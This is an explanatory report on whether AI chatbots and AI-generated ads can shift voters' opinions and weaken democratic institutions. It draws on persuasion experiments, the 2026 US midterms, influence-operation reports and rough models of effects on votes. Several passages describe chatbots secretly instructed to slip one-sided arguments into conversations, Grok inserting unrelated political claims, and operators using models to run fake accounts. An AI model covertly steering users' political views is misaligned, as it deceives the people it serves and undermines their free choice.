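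The participants first gave their views on government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of these subjects and a caller with a male or female voice. The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) that the calls lasted two to three minutes and used GPT-4o with 14 synthetic voices. The caller asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. On average, people moved towards the caller's side.

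The main purpose was to find out why men seem more politically persuasive than women in some earlier research. Human speakers differ in what they say as well as how they sound, but an AI can follow the same instructions in any voice. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's summary, reports a penalty for female voices used to argue for positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

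The study shows that a short spoken conversation with an AI can change opinions among people who have agreed to take the call and know beforehand that they will be dealing with an AI. A campaign calling strangers would first have to get them to pick up and stay on the line. Some might also resent the call. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most experiments ignore whether people regard such contact as legitimate.

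### What it costs to persuade a voter

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: a person must receive a message before she can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used this idea to compare chatbots with political advertising. For either method,

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who change their minds

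They first estimated how many people change their minds. In a survey experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was just as persuasive. In another experiment covering three issues, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. These results are less favourable to AI than those of most of the persuasion experiments, perhaps because the chatbots wrote only about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation.

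The researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, which works out to $3.63 each, plus about 5 cents to run the model. They also tried offering people $1 to take part, and estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. For comparison, they assumed that showing one person an unskippable YouTube advertisement costs 5 cents.

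| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Of the $3.68, cheaper AI could save only the 5 cents spent on running the model. If running it cost nothing, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to $73. The rest of the money buys attention, which a campaign has to compete with everyone else to get. Some campaigns tried AI text messages before the 2026 midterms, as CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), but a text is as easy to ignore as an advertisement.

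The chatbots' apparent price advantage depends on an assumption by Chen and colleagues that advertisements have only 1 percent of their survey effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of theirs. The 1 percent figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about advertising. The median estimate was 14 percent, which would cut the cost of persuading a voter through advertising from $100 to about $7. Advertising is cheaper than every chatbot method in the table if it keeps more than about 2 percent of its survey effect. If chatbots also kept only 14 percent, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

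When people are free to ignore them, chatbots probably lose less of their effect than advertisements do, because someone who replies to a chatbot is paying at least some attention. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid participants from Prolific, so assuming no loss would overstate the chatbot's effect.

Chatbot persuasion was also hard to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, and reaching all of them would produce an estimated 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering payment, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Spread across the United States, those votes would seldom change a national result, but they could decide a close contest if a campaign could concentrate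 them there.

More persuasive models would help a campaign, but probably less than a larger audience would. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this argument about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

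### What happens when campaigns contact voters

Evidence from real campaigns makes it believable that an effect measured in a survey could shrink by 99 percent in a general election. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, run in 2015 and 2016 with the canvassing organisation Working America. Their best estimate is that campaign contact has zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most of the evidence concerns letters, phone calls and visits, with less on television and online advertising.

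Campaign contact usually had no effect close to an election. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day most voters have already heard the arguments they care about and can learn most of what they want to know from party labels. The same methods did change some people's minds when used many months before an election, but the effect wore off before they voted. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain the lack of effect close to the election, because the experiments randomly chose which individuals a campaign contacted, and the other side did not know who they were.

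This gives some reason to doubt that the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters in Lin's experiment would have lasted until they voted. It is weaker evidence about attitudes to policy or democracy, because the field experiments measured votes for candidates. Canvassers also differ from AI assistants in that people don't consult them every day.

Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact could change votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels do not settle the choice. These exceptions may matter more for democratic institutions than the average effect does, because party members decide in primaries whether to nominate a politician who breaks democratic rules, and voters in some countries decide on constitutional changes by referendum. A more persuasive campaigner could therefore influence these decisions.

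Campaigns could also persuade some voters in general elections by investing heavily in finding those who were persuadable. Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to identify them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than its usual targeting would have, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). AI might help smaller campaigns afford this kind of search, even if its arguments were no better than a canvasser's, but these experiments did not test that.

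### When voters start the conversation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues from evidence of this kind that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad.

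The experiments support his point about attention more clearly than his point about existing opinions. Velez and Chen both had trouble getting people into a persuasive conversation, but those who had one often changed their minds, including many who were opposed at first. Existing opinions seem to be a serious obstacle mainly where party loyalty is involved.

Simon's point about attention is also weaker when voters start the conversation themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to vote strategically in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from finishing in the top two, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Nobody had to pay for her attention. Bass and Raman were both Democrats, so she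 could not choose between them by party.

The audience for such advice is growing. About half of American adults used chatbots in June 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 percent planned to get political information from chatbots (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026).

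Velez and colleagues reply that political conversations are still rare. They cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation. They also expect people who discuss politics with chatbots to be unusually interested in it and therefore hard to persuade. Many may be, but someone who asks how to vote is probably undecided about at least one contest.

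A large share of voters can ask chatbots about an election even if only a small share of conversations are about it. Someone who has ten conversations a week will have about 200 in twenty weeks. If she asks about an election in one of them, elections account for 0.5 percent of her conversations, close to the figure for Claude. If everyone did the same, every user would have consulted a chatbot about the election. Some people ask repeatedly and many never ask, so the true share of users must be lower. Researchers would need to count people rather than conversations to measure it.

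These conversations also change who can persuade people. A campaign has to buy each conversation, whereas a chatbot company already has them and could bias the answers with one change to its instructions. The UBI experiment is weak evidence about that risk, because its chatbot had to wait for an opening and then make a brief remark. The social media pilot is a closer test, but it paid participants to take part in the discussion, and the topic was social media rather than an election. A better test would randomly assign people who already use a chatbot for voting advice to a balanced version or a slightly biased one, then check how they voted. Running it during a close election could change the result, so researchers would have to use an invented contest or one whose outcome was not in doubt.

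## What has been observed in elections and influence operations

The November 2026 American midterms are the largest recent case of campaigns and foreign operatives using AI in a real election, but no one can observe how the same election would have gone without it.

### Advertisements and text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies they spent at most about $62,000 in 2024. Total ad spending in the 2026 cycle exceeded $7 billion (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska*), so the known AI ads accounted for less than 3 percent of it.

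Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project find AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for artificial images themselves. They had found 33 ads by May and 164 by early September, according to the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). By mid-October they had found 220, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). They call their totals an undercount, because no federal rule requires advertisers to disclose AI and 69 percent of the ads on the September list had no disclaimer. If a campaign used AI only to write the script, outsiders would probably not notice.

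Many of these ads are more like cartoons than forgeries. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes one by Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, that shows his rival shoveling money into a furnace. Other ads could mislead viewers. The fact-checking site PolitiFact examined clips in which James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, seems to read his own X posts aloud. The posts are real, but he never read them on camera.

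Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the persuasion experiments tested. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in heavily Republican West Virginia, used one even though he told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters, and it can then hold thousands of conversations a day. They use these conversations to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds.

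Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters targeted in one such campaign replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If the chatbot lastingly won over 5 percent of those who replied, as in Chen's experiment on tuition fees, it would change about 85 minds, and probably fewer votes. The low reply rate means that the chatbot reached few people, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot persuaded them.

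### Is AI persuasion missing from the results?

Tadepalli argues that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to real elections. Any campaign can use a technology that persuades better than expert humans, so he expects its effects to be visible by now. He says Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI ads. If those ads had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and the Republicans lost badly. He adds that the campaigns themselves acknowledged the ads had not been very effective.

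The polls underestimated Democrats by four points, which is reasonable evidence that AI did not produce a large Republican swing. A large swing was unlikely anyway, because AI ads were less than 3 percent of the advertising. If they gained the Republicans half a point, the polling error would have been four and a half points without them. No one could detect that difference, because polls miss for other reasons, such as wrong guesses about who will turn out. Polls also pick up people who changed their minds before the last interviews, so a polling error could reveal only persuasion that happened after then.

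The national mood had a much larger influence. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War. In April, before most of the AI ads had run, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) already called the Republican majorities "imperiled". A party that expects to lose may also be more willing to experiment, so the AI ads may partly be a result of the party's poor prospects. In Hungary, Fidesz used AI-generated videos against Péter Magyar before its defeat in April 2026, but that result is no better as a test of AI persuasion.

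The ads may also have won some votes and lost as many to a backlash, which would leave the total unchanged. Democrats mostly avoided AI ads and told voters that the Republican ones showed a party that doesn't care about the truth, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

Comparing races would be better than using a national total, because the national mood affects every race. But if researchers had 30 close races, half with heavy AI advertising, and polling errors had a standard deviation of 5 points across races, the true effect of that advertising would have to be about 5 points for them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They would also have to allow for ordinary advertising, which differed greatly from state to state. In late October, pro-Democratic advertisers accounted for 93 percent of the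 spending in Georgia's Senate race and 33 percent in Texas's.

Tadepalli's evidence is also mostly about a different use of AI from the one tested in the experiments that impressed him. Those experiments tested conversations, in which a model can make dozens of claims and answer objections. An AI-generated video is an ordinary advertisement that cost less to make, and the experiments give no reason to expect it to be unusually persuasive. The text messages are a fairer test, and he convincingly blames their results on the difficulty of getting voters' attention, as Simon did. He doesn't consider voters who choose to consult a chatbot.

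### The Talarico video

On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video on X that falsely accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The video, which was probably AI-generated, drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, and X then suspended the account. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that specialises in fake whistleblowers and had made a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

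The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, according to Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the matter. The month before, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms.

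The cause was probably a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. For a few hours after an accusation appears, the people making it may be the only ones who have written about it. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) had already shown that hostile groups can influence chatbots by targeting such gaps. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting the chatbots or merely benefited from them.

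She also argues that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Nobody has shown this, because neither company has said how many people asked about it. A voter would normally have to hear the rumour before asking, so the chatbots probably confirmed the claim for people who were already wondering more than they spread it. That could still matter, because someone who doubts an anonymous video may stop doubting when Google appears to back it up.

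### Voters who ask a chatbot

In mid-October, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults and found that 8 percent were using chatbots for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). This figure counts people rather than conversations, so it avoids the problem with Anthropic's figures for Claude.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report, lists what these people wanted. Among them, 71 percent used chatbots to check things they had heard, the situation in which the Talarico answers would have done most harm. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That is

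0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032

or about 3 percent of American adults, roughly 8 or 9 million people. The margins of error put the true share between about 2 and 4 percent. Some of them may have wanted only a way of comparing candidates, not the name of one.

Pew's 8 percent is hard to reconcile with two other figures. It is well below the 15 percent of voters in Caucus AI's May poll who planned to ask chatbots, so either many changed their minds or the two questions measured different things. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes an estimate, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned firm, that chatbots get 650,000 political questions a week. If those questions all came from the roughly 21 million adults in Pew's 8 percent, each person would ask about one every eight months. The estimate is probably too low, unless most of these people ask only once or twice in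 a campaign.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, found that 63 percent were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. But people also see AI-written answers at the top of ordinary search results, and may not think of this as using a chatbot.

Researchers who audited the answers disagree about how bad they are. States United found factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's in late 2025, and none in early 2026. But CyberScoop, a technology news site, pointed out that ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time. Someone who relies on an incomplete list may never learn that a candidate exists, even though the list contains no false statement.

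Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* describes a larger audit of 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms on 63 closely fought races. The audit found wrong and outdated information about both voting and candidates, with large differences between platforms and between answers in English and Spanish. These findings do not necessarily contradict those of States United, which tested two platforms and ran its second round in only three states.

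The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' advice on whom to vote for, which neither audit covered, before the Netherlands' election in October 2025. It gave four chatbots sets of political views that matched particular parties and asked which party to choose. In 56 percent of cases the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even when the views matched theirs exactly. The advice was badly skewed without anyone having to instruct the chatbots to favour the two parties.

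Chatbots can also help voters. In *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, Californians who used a chatbot built on the state's official voter guides answered in-depth questions about ballot measures better than people who used an ordinary digital guide. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in which an AI guide improved the match between their policy preferences and the candidates they chose. Both tools relied on vetted sources, but general-purpose chatbots may also do reasonably well. In experiments reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, people learned about as much about political issues from chatbots as from searching the web.

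However, a better policy match between voters and candidates is not always good for democracy. A voting guide that compares only policies could advise a voter accurately on taxes and immigration and still steer her towards a candidate who intends to ignore the courts.

### What AI companies report about influence operations

AI companies can see how customers use their models, and since May 2024 OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT. The first report described five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. The operations used the model mainly to write and translate comments and articles. Some also had it write replies to their own posts, so that the posts would seem to have an audience.

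OpenAI used the Breakout Scale to rate how far the operations' material spread. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he joined the company and worked on these reports.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the first community on any of them |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
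| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It prompts a government response or other action, or a call for violence |

None of the five operations rated higher than 2. Investigators can apply the scale while an operation is still running, because they don't need to know whether anyone believed the material. For the same reason, a rating cannot show how many opinions changed. The scale also predates the chatbots that now answer questions about the news. When Gemini repeated the claim about Talarico, the claim had spread beyond social media, but not to a newspaper or a celebrity's feed.

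Tadepalli cites the ratings as evidence that even highly motivated operators fail to persuade anyone. They are good evidence about those five operations, but they date from two and a half years before the midterms. OpenAI also closed the accounts it found, which may have stopped some operations before they could grow.

The methods have since become more ambitious. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to write posts and to decide when each of its more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The operators had clients in several countries and seemed to want steady engagement with real users more than viral posts. Anthropic found that the accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content had gone viral. An operation that aims for steady engagement would score low on a scale based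 on spread to new communities, even if it was doing what its clients wanted.

Storm-1516's video is the clearest foreign case of 2026, and other cases from that year are harder to assess. OECD's *AI-Generated Avatars Spread Pro-Trump Disinformation Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that realistic avatars posing as Trump supporters had "flooded" social media, which describes the amount of material but not its effect on anyone's views. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts, uncovered by the watchdog Midas Project, that argued against American controls on chip exports. He doubts that a random account has ever changed anyone's mind about chips. He may be right, but people seldom remember where they picked up an opinion, and such accounts may be meant to make a position look popular to politicians rather than to win over the public.

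### Romania, Slovakia and Moldova

In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed well behind the leaders in most polls, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Two weeks later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election because of suspected manipulation, mostly on TikTok.

The intelligence files that the government released that December mostly describe things other than AI, although people often mention this case in discussions of AI and democracy. According to the files, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and one user paid others $381,000 in a month to promote Georgescu. TikTok's recommendation system then spread the videos widely, and the authorities complained that TikTok had not treated them as political advertising.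 Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him. The fake accounts, the payments, TikTok's recommendations and the party's mistake could all have occurred without generative AI.

The files also do not show how many votes the campaign changed. When Romania repeated the election in May 2025, the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41 percent in the first round, compared with the 37 percent he and Georgescu had won together the previous November. Most of Georgescu's voters evidently wanted a far-right candidate and did not need TikTok to stay interested in one. Simion lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest.

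The greatest strain on Romania's institutions may have come from a court's decision to cancel a national election, which it based partly on intelligence reports. Millions of people had reason to feel that the court had thrown away their votes. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned soon afterwards that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. An influence operation that persuades hardly anyone can therefore still damage trust in elections if the authorities believe it succeeded.

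AI was more important in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. The law restricted campaigning and media coverage in the final 48 hours, which made the recording harder to rebut. Progressive Slovakia got 18 percent of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which got 23 percent. The recording may have cost Šimečka some votes, though nobody knows how many. Some foreign commentators called this the first election that a deepfake had swung, but five points is a large gap to attribute to two days of rumour, Smer had led most polls for months, and Slovak politicians helped spread the recording.

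In Moldova, operatives tried to buy votes directly before the October 2024 referendum on European Union membership. Police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman with ties to Russia, had sent about $15 million to more than 130,000 people in one month. That is about $115 each, somewhat more than Chen and colleagues estimate it costs to persuade a voter with a chatbot. The referendum passed with 50.4 percent of the vote. An operation that can afford bribes on this scale can threaten a close vote without AI.

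### What observers cannot see

Some effects would be too slow to notice in a single election. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that AI is adding to Americans' loss of faith in institutions that are supposed to tell them what is true (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). Suppose AI lowered support for democracy by 0.0125 SD a year, doubling the speed of the generational decline in the United States. Two surveys of 2,000 people each would have to be about seven years apart to have an 80 percent chance of detecting AI's contribution, even if nothing else were changing. Researchers would still have to show that AI was responsible, and they would have no control group because almost everyone in the country would have encountered it by then.

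Other uses of AI are difficult or impossible for outsiders to detect. Republican strategists used AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the war with Iran, according to Axios. If a simulation helps a candidate choose a better argument, voters hear the argument from the candidate, and no one outside the campaign knows that AI was involved. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers slightly. The regular checks that Velez and colleagues proposed would detect this only if outsiders asked about the right subjects, and would miss slanted answers that depended on who was asking.

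AI companies' threat reports have a similar gap. OpenAI can look for operations that use ChatGPT, but it cannot see what people do with an open model on their own computers, and a competent operator who reads the reports will know this. Investigators also tend to find careless operators, such as those in OpenAI's first report who posted the chatbot's refusal messages by mistake. If skilled operators get caught less often, the published cases make influence operations look less effective than they are. This error is probably limited, because material that reaches millions of people attracts journalists and researchers, as the Talarico video did within a day. A hidden success is more likely to be small, such as swaying a few thousand voters in a primary or a local referendum, where few people are looking and a modest effect can decide the result.

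## Models: from a change in opinion to a risk for institutions

No one has measured the whole path from a chatbot's argument to a weaker court. We can still get a rough idea of the risk by multiplying the measurements that do exist, starting with

average shift in opinion = share of people reached × effect on those reached

Suppose a party's chatbot texts every American adult to argue for weaker checks on the government. If 1.7 percent reply, as in the campaign Tadepalli described, and each reply leads to a conversation as persuasive as the overt one about universal basic income (UBI), the average shift is

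0.017 × 0.36 = 0.006 SD

Now suppose that every chatbot company secretly instructs its models to make the same case. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to the Pew survey cited by McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. If eight weeks of this affects them as much as the stealth group in the UBI experiment, the average shift is

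0.5 × 0.034 = 0.017 SD

The hidden instructions have a tenth of the effect per person but reach about thirty times as many people, so they shift opinion nearly three times as much overall. The 0.034 figure already includes users who never heard the argument, so it doesn't need to be reduced further to account for them.

### From opinion to institutions

To use Claassen's coefficient, we must first convert these shifts, because his SD measures differences between countries and years rather than between people. Countries differ less than people do, so a given shift is larger on his scale. We assume that differences between countries and years make up a tenth of the variance in people's answers, which makes one SD between people equal to three of his (√(0.9/0.1) = 3).

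The table uses his estimates for democracies, which are 0.318 points the next year and 14.78 points eventually per SD of support. The last row replaces the next-year estimate with the range that Tai and colleagues' larger dataset implies, from −0.90 to 0.83.

| | Text campaign | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in support, SD between people | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| The same fall on Claassen's scale | 0.018 | 0.051 |
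| Loss of democracy the next year (points out of 100) | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Eventual loss if the fall is permanent (points) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Next year's change, allowing for uncertainty (points) | −0.015 to +0.016 | −0.04 to +0.05 |

Once the uncertainty is included, the estimated effect could be either positive or negative. But every figure for the next year is tiny compared with the 18 points the United States lost between 2024 and 2025. Based on Claassen's figures, AI would eventually cause a loss of that size if it lowered support by about 0.4 SD across the whole population and kept it there. That is slightly more than the drop expected if every adult had the overt conversation and its effect never faded.

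The weakest assumption is that views on democracy move as easily as views on UBI. It also matters which side the chatbot takes, because most people favour democracy and an antidemocratic chatbot would mostly be arguing against its users' views. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people who had supported UBI moved 0.42 SD in the overt conversation, compared with 0.22 SD for opponents. Under stealth persuasion, supporters moved less than opponents (0.022 SD compared with 0.057 SD), probably because arguments against UBI were harder to slip in and the model often acknowledged the policy's benefits first. If attitudes to democracy followed the same pattern, the text campaign would shift opinion by 0.007 SD and the hidden instructions by 0.011 SD, so the two effects would be much closer together.

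The people who reply to a campaign's text may also be unusual. They could be keen partisans who enjoy arguing and won't change their minds, or people with free time and no strong views, who might be easier to persuade than the average participant in the experiment.

### From opinion to votes

Institutions can also change abruptly when an election changes who governs. The overt conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. If we treat that as a vote on a ballot measure, the text campaign would change the result by

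0.017 × 21 = 0.36 percentage points

Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the gap between the sides changes by about 0.7 points. This would decide only very close votes. Moldova's referendum on European Union membership, which passed with 50.4 percent, would have ended in a virtual tie.

The estimate of 0.36 points is too high for most campaigns. The UBI chatbot always argued against the participant's view, whereas a campaign that texts everyone will reach many people who already agree with it. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in the American presidential experiment, talking to a chatbot that shared a participant's views had little effect. If half the people who reply already agree with the campaign, the estimate falls to 0.18 points. Opinions of presidential candidates are also harder to change.

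The same method gives an estimate of half a point for the hidden instructions, but the experiment's result for that item was so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.9. Velez and colleagues note that small effects could matter in a close election.

The chance that such a campaign changes the winner depends on how close the race is expected to be. Suppose forecasters consider a two-candidate race even, and their errors in predicting the gap between the candidates have a standard deviation of 5 points. A swing of 0.7 points in that gap then has about a 6 percent chance of changing the winner. If one candidate is 10 points ahead in the forecast, the chance is below 1 percent.

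Now suppose that one of the candidates in the even race would do as much damage as the United States suffered between 2024 and 2025. The text campaign's expected cost to democracy is then

0.057 × 18 = 1 point

which is more than a hundred times the loss from lower support in the table. If the effect on votes were a tenth as large, the expected loss would still be 0.1 points. These are averages over many imagined elections, in most of which the campaign would change nothing. Still, on these assumptions AI endangers institutions mainly by deciding a close election, and it could do that by arguing about taxes.

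If both parties use equally good chatbots, their effects on votes tend to cancel out, but a party that reaches twice as many people as its rival keeps half of its effect. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (October 2025) predicted that one side would use AI much more than the other and might gain a systematic advantage. Republicans did pay for most of the AI advertising, but they lost.

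Some effects would add up rather than cancel. If each party's chatbot convinces people that the other party plans to rig the election, the effects on votes may cancel out, but supporters of both parties may become more willing to accept cheating by their own side.

### When one company controls the chatbot

The calculation for hidden instructions assumes that every company takes part, but one company with a large share of users could produce much of the effect alone, without paying to reach people. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. David Rand, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, argues in Futurism's *Based Voters* that companies could meaningfully change people's minds by setting up their models to favour one side.

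A subtler company could wait for users to bring up politics. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that 5 to 18 percent of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Anthropic's figure for Claude is 5.75 percent if politics includes public policy and social issues. In most of the political queries in the two collections, users asked for facts rather than advice about whom to vote for. But a company could also slant factual answers, for instance by leaving out a court ruling against the government.

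About 3 percent of American adults wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to choose a candidate in 2026. If slanted answers changed the votes of one in ten of them, the result would move by 0.3 points, nearly as much as in the text campaign. One in ten is a guess, because no one has tested this in a real election.

The best reply is that users and journalists notice. Grok's behaviour became news within days, and a company that argues openly may also annoy its customers. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from stealth conversations and generated new replies under the overt instructions. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer rated the original stealth replies 0.41 SD higher. This evidence is indirect because no users saw the new replies.

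A chatbot also persuades people less once they suspect it of bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent, so most of the effect remained. A government or rival party could use false accusations of bias to make an accurate chatbot less convincing.

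### When a government leans on the company

Officeholders who want to weaken courts or elections have more reason than most companies to slant what citizens read. They can pressure an AI company by threatening investigations, withholding contracts or blocking its products. China's rules for generative AI already require content to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". Neutrality is a reasonable requirement, but the order lets the government judge whether a company has met it.

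Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that measures against manipulation carry the same risk. They write that a government could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms, and could use official counter-messaging tools to suppress dissent or promote itself. They also think companies may avoid useful reforms for fear of alienating powerful politicians.

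None of this shows that an elected government has slanted a popular chatbot to stay in power. Such an attempt would be hard to keep secret where citizens can choose between several companies, some of them foreign, or run an open model themselves. Even substantial control over information may not be enough to keep a government in power, since Orbán lost, though only after sixteen years in office.

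### Effects that build up over years

An effect of 0.034 SD in eight weeks would become 0.22 SD in a year if nothing faded. With fading, repeated persuasion approaches a limit:

limit = gain per period / (1 − share that survives to the next period)

In the pilot study on social media, about 60 percent of the effect survived for three weeks. At that rate about 26 percent would survive for eight weeks, and the limit would be

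0.034 / (1 − 0.26) = 0.046 SD

so years of stealth persuasion would achieve little more than the first eight weeks did. If 90 percent survived instead, the limit would be 0.34 SD, almost as much as the overt conversation's immediate effect. The danger therefore depends heavily on how quickly people forget, which researchers have measured for only a few topics.

The weekly surveys in the UBI experiment showed no build-up, but they were unlikely to detect one because most took place before the majority of the stealth group had encountered the subject. Claassen's thermostatic response, if it exists, would also limit a long decline.

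People may also pass a chatbot's argument on to friends. The experiments treat each participant separately, so they would miss most of this. If every two people persuaded went on to persuade one more on average, and so on, the total effect would double (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2) but still be small.

### Invented crowds

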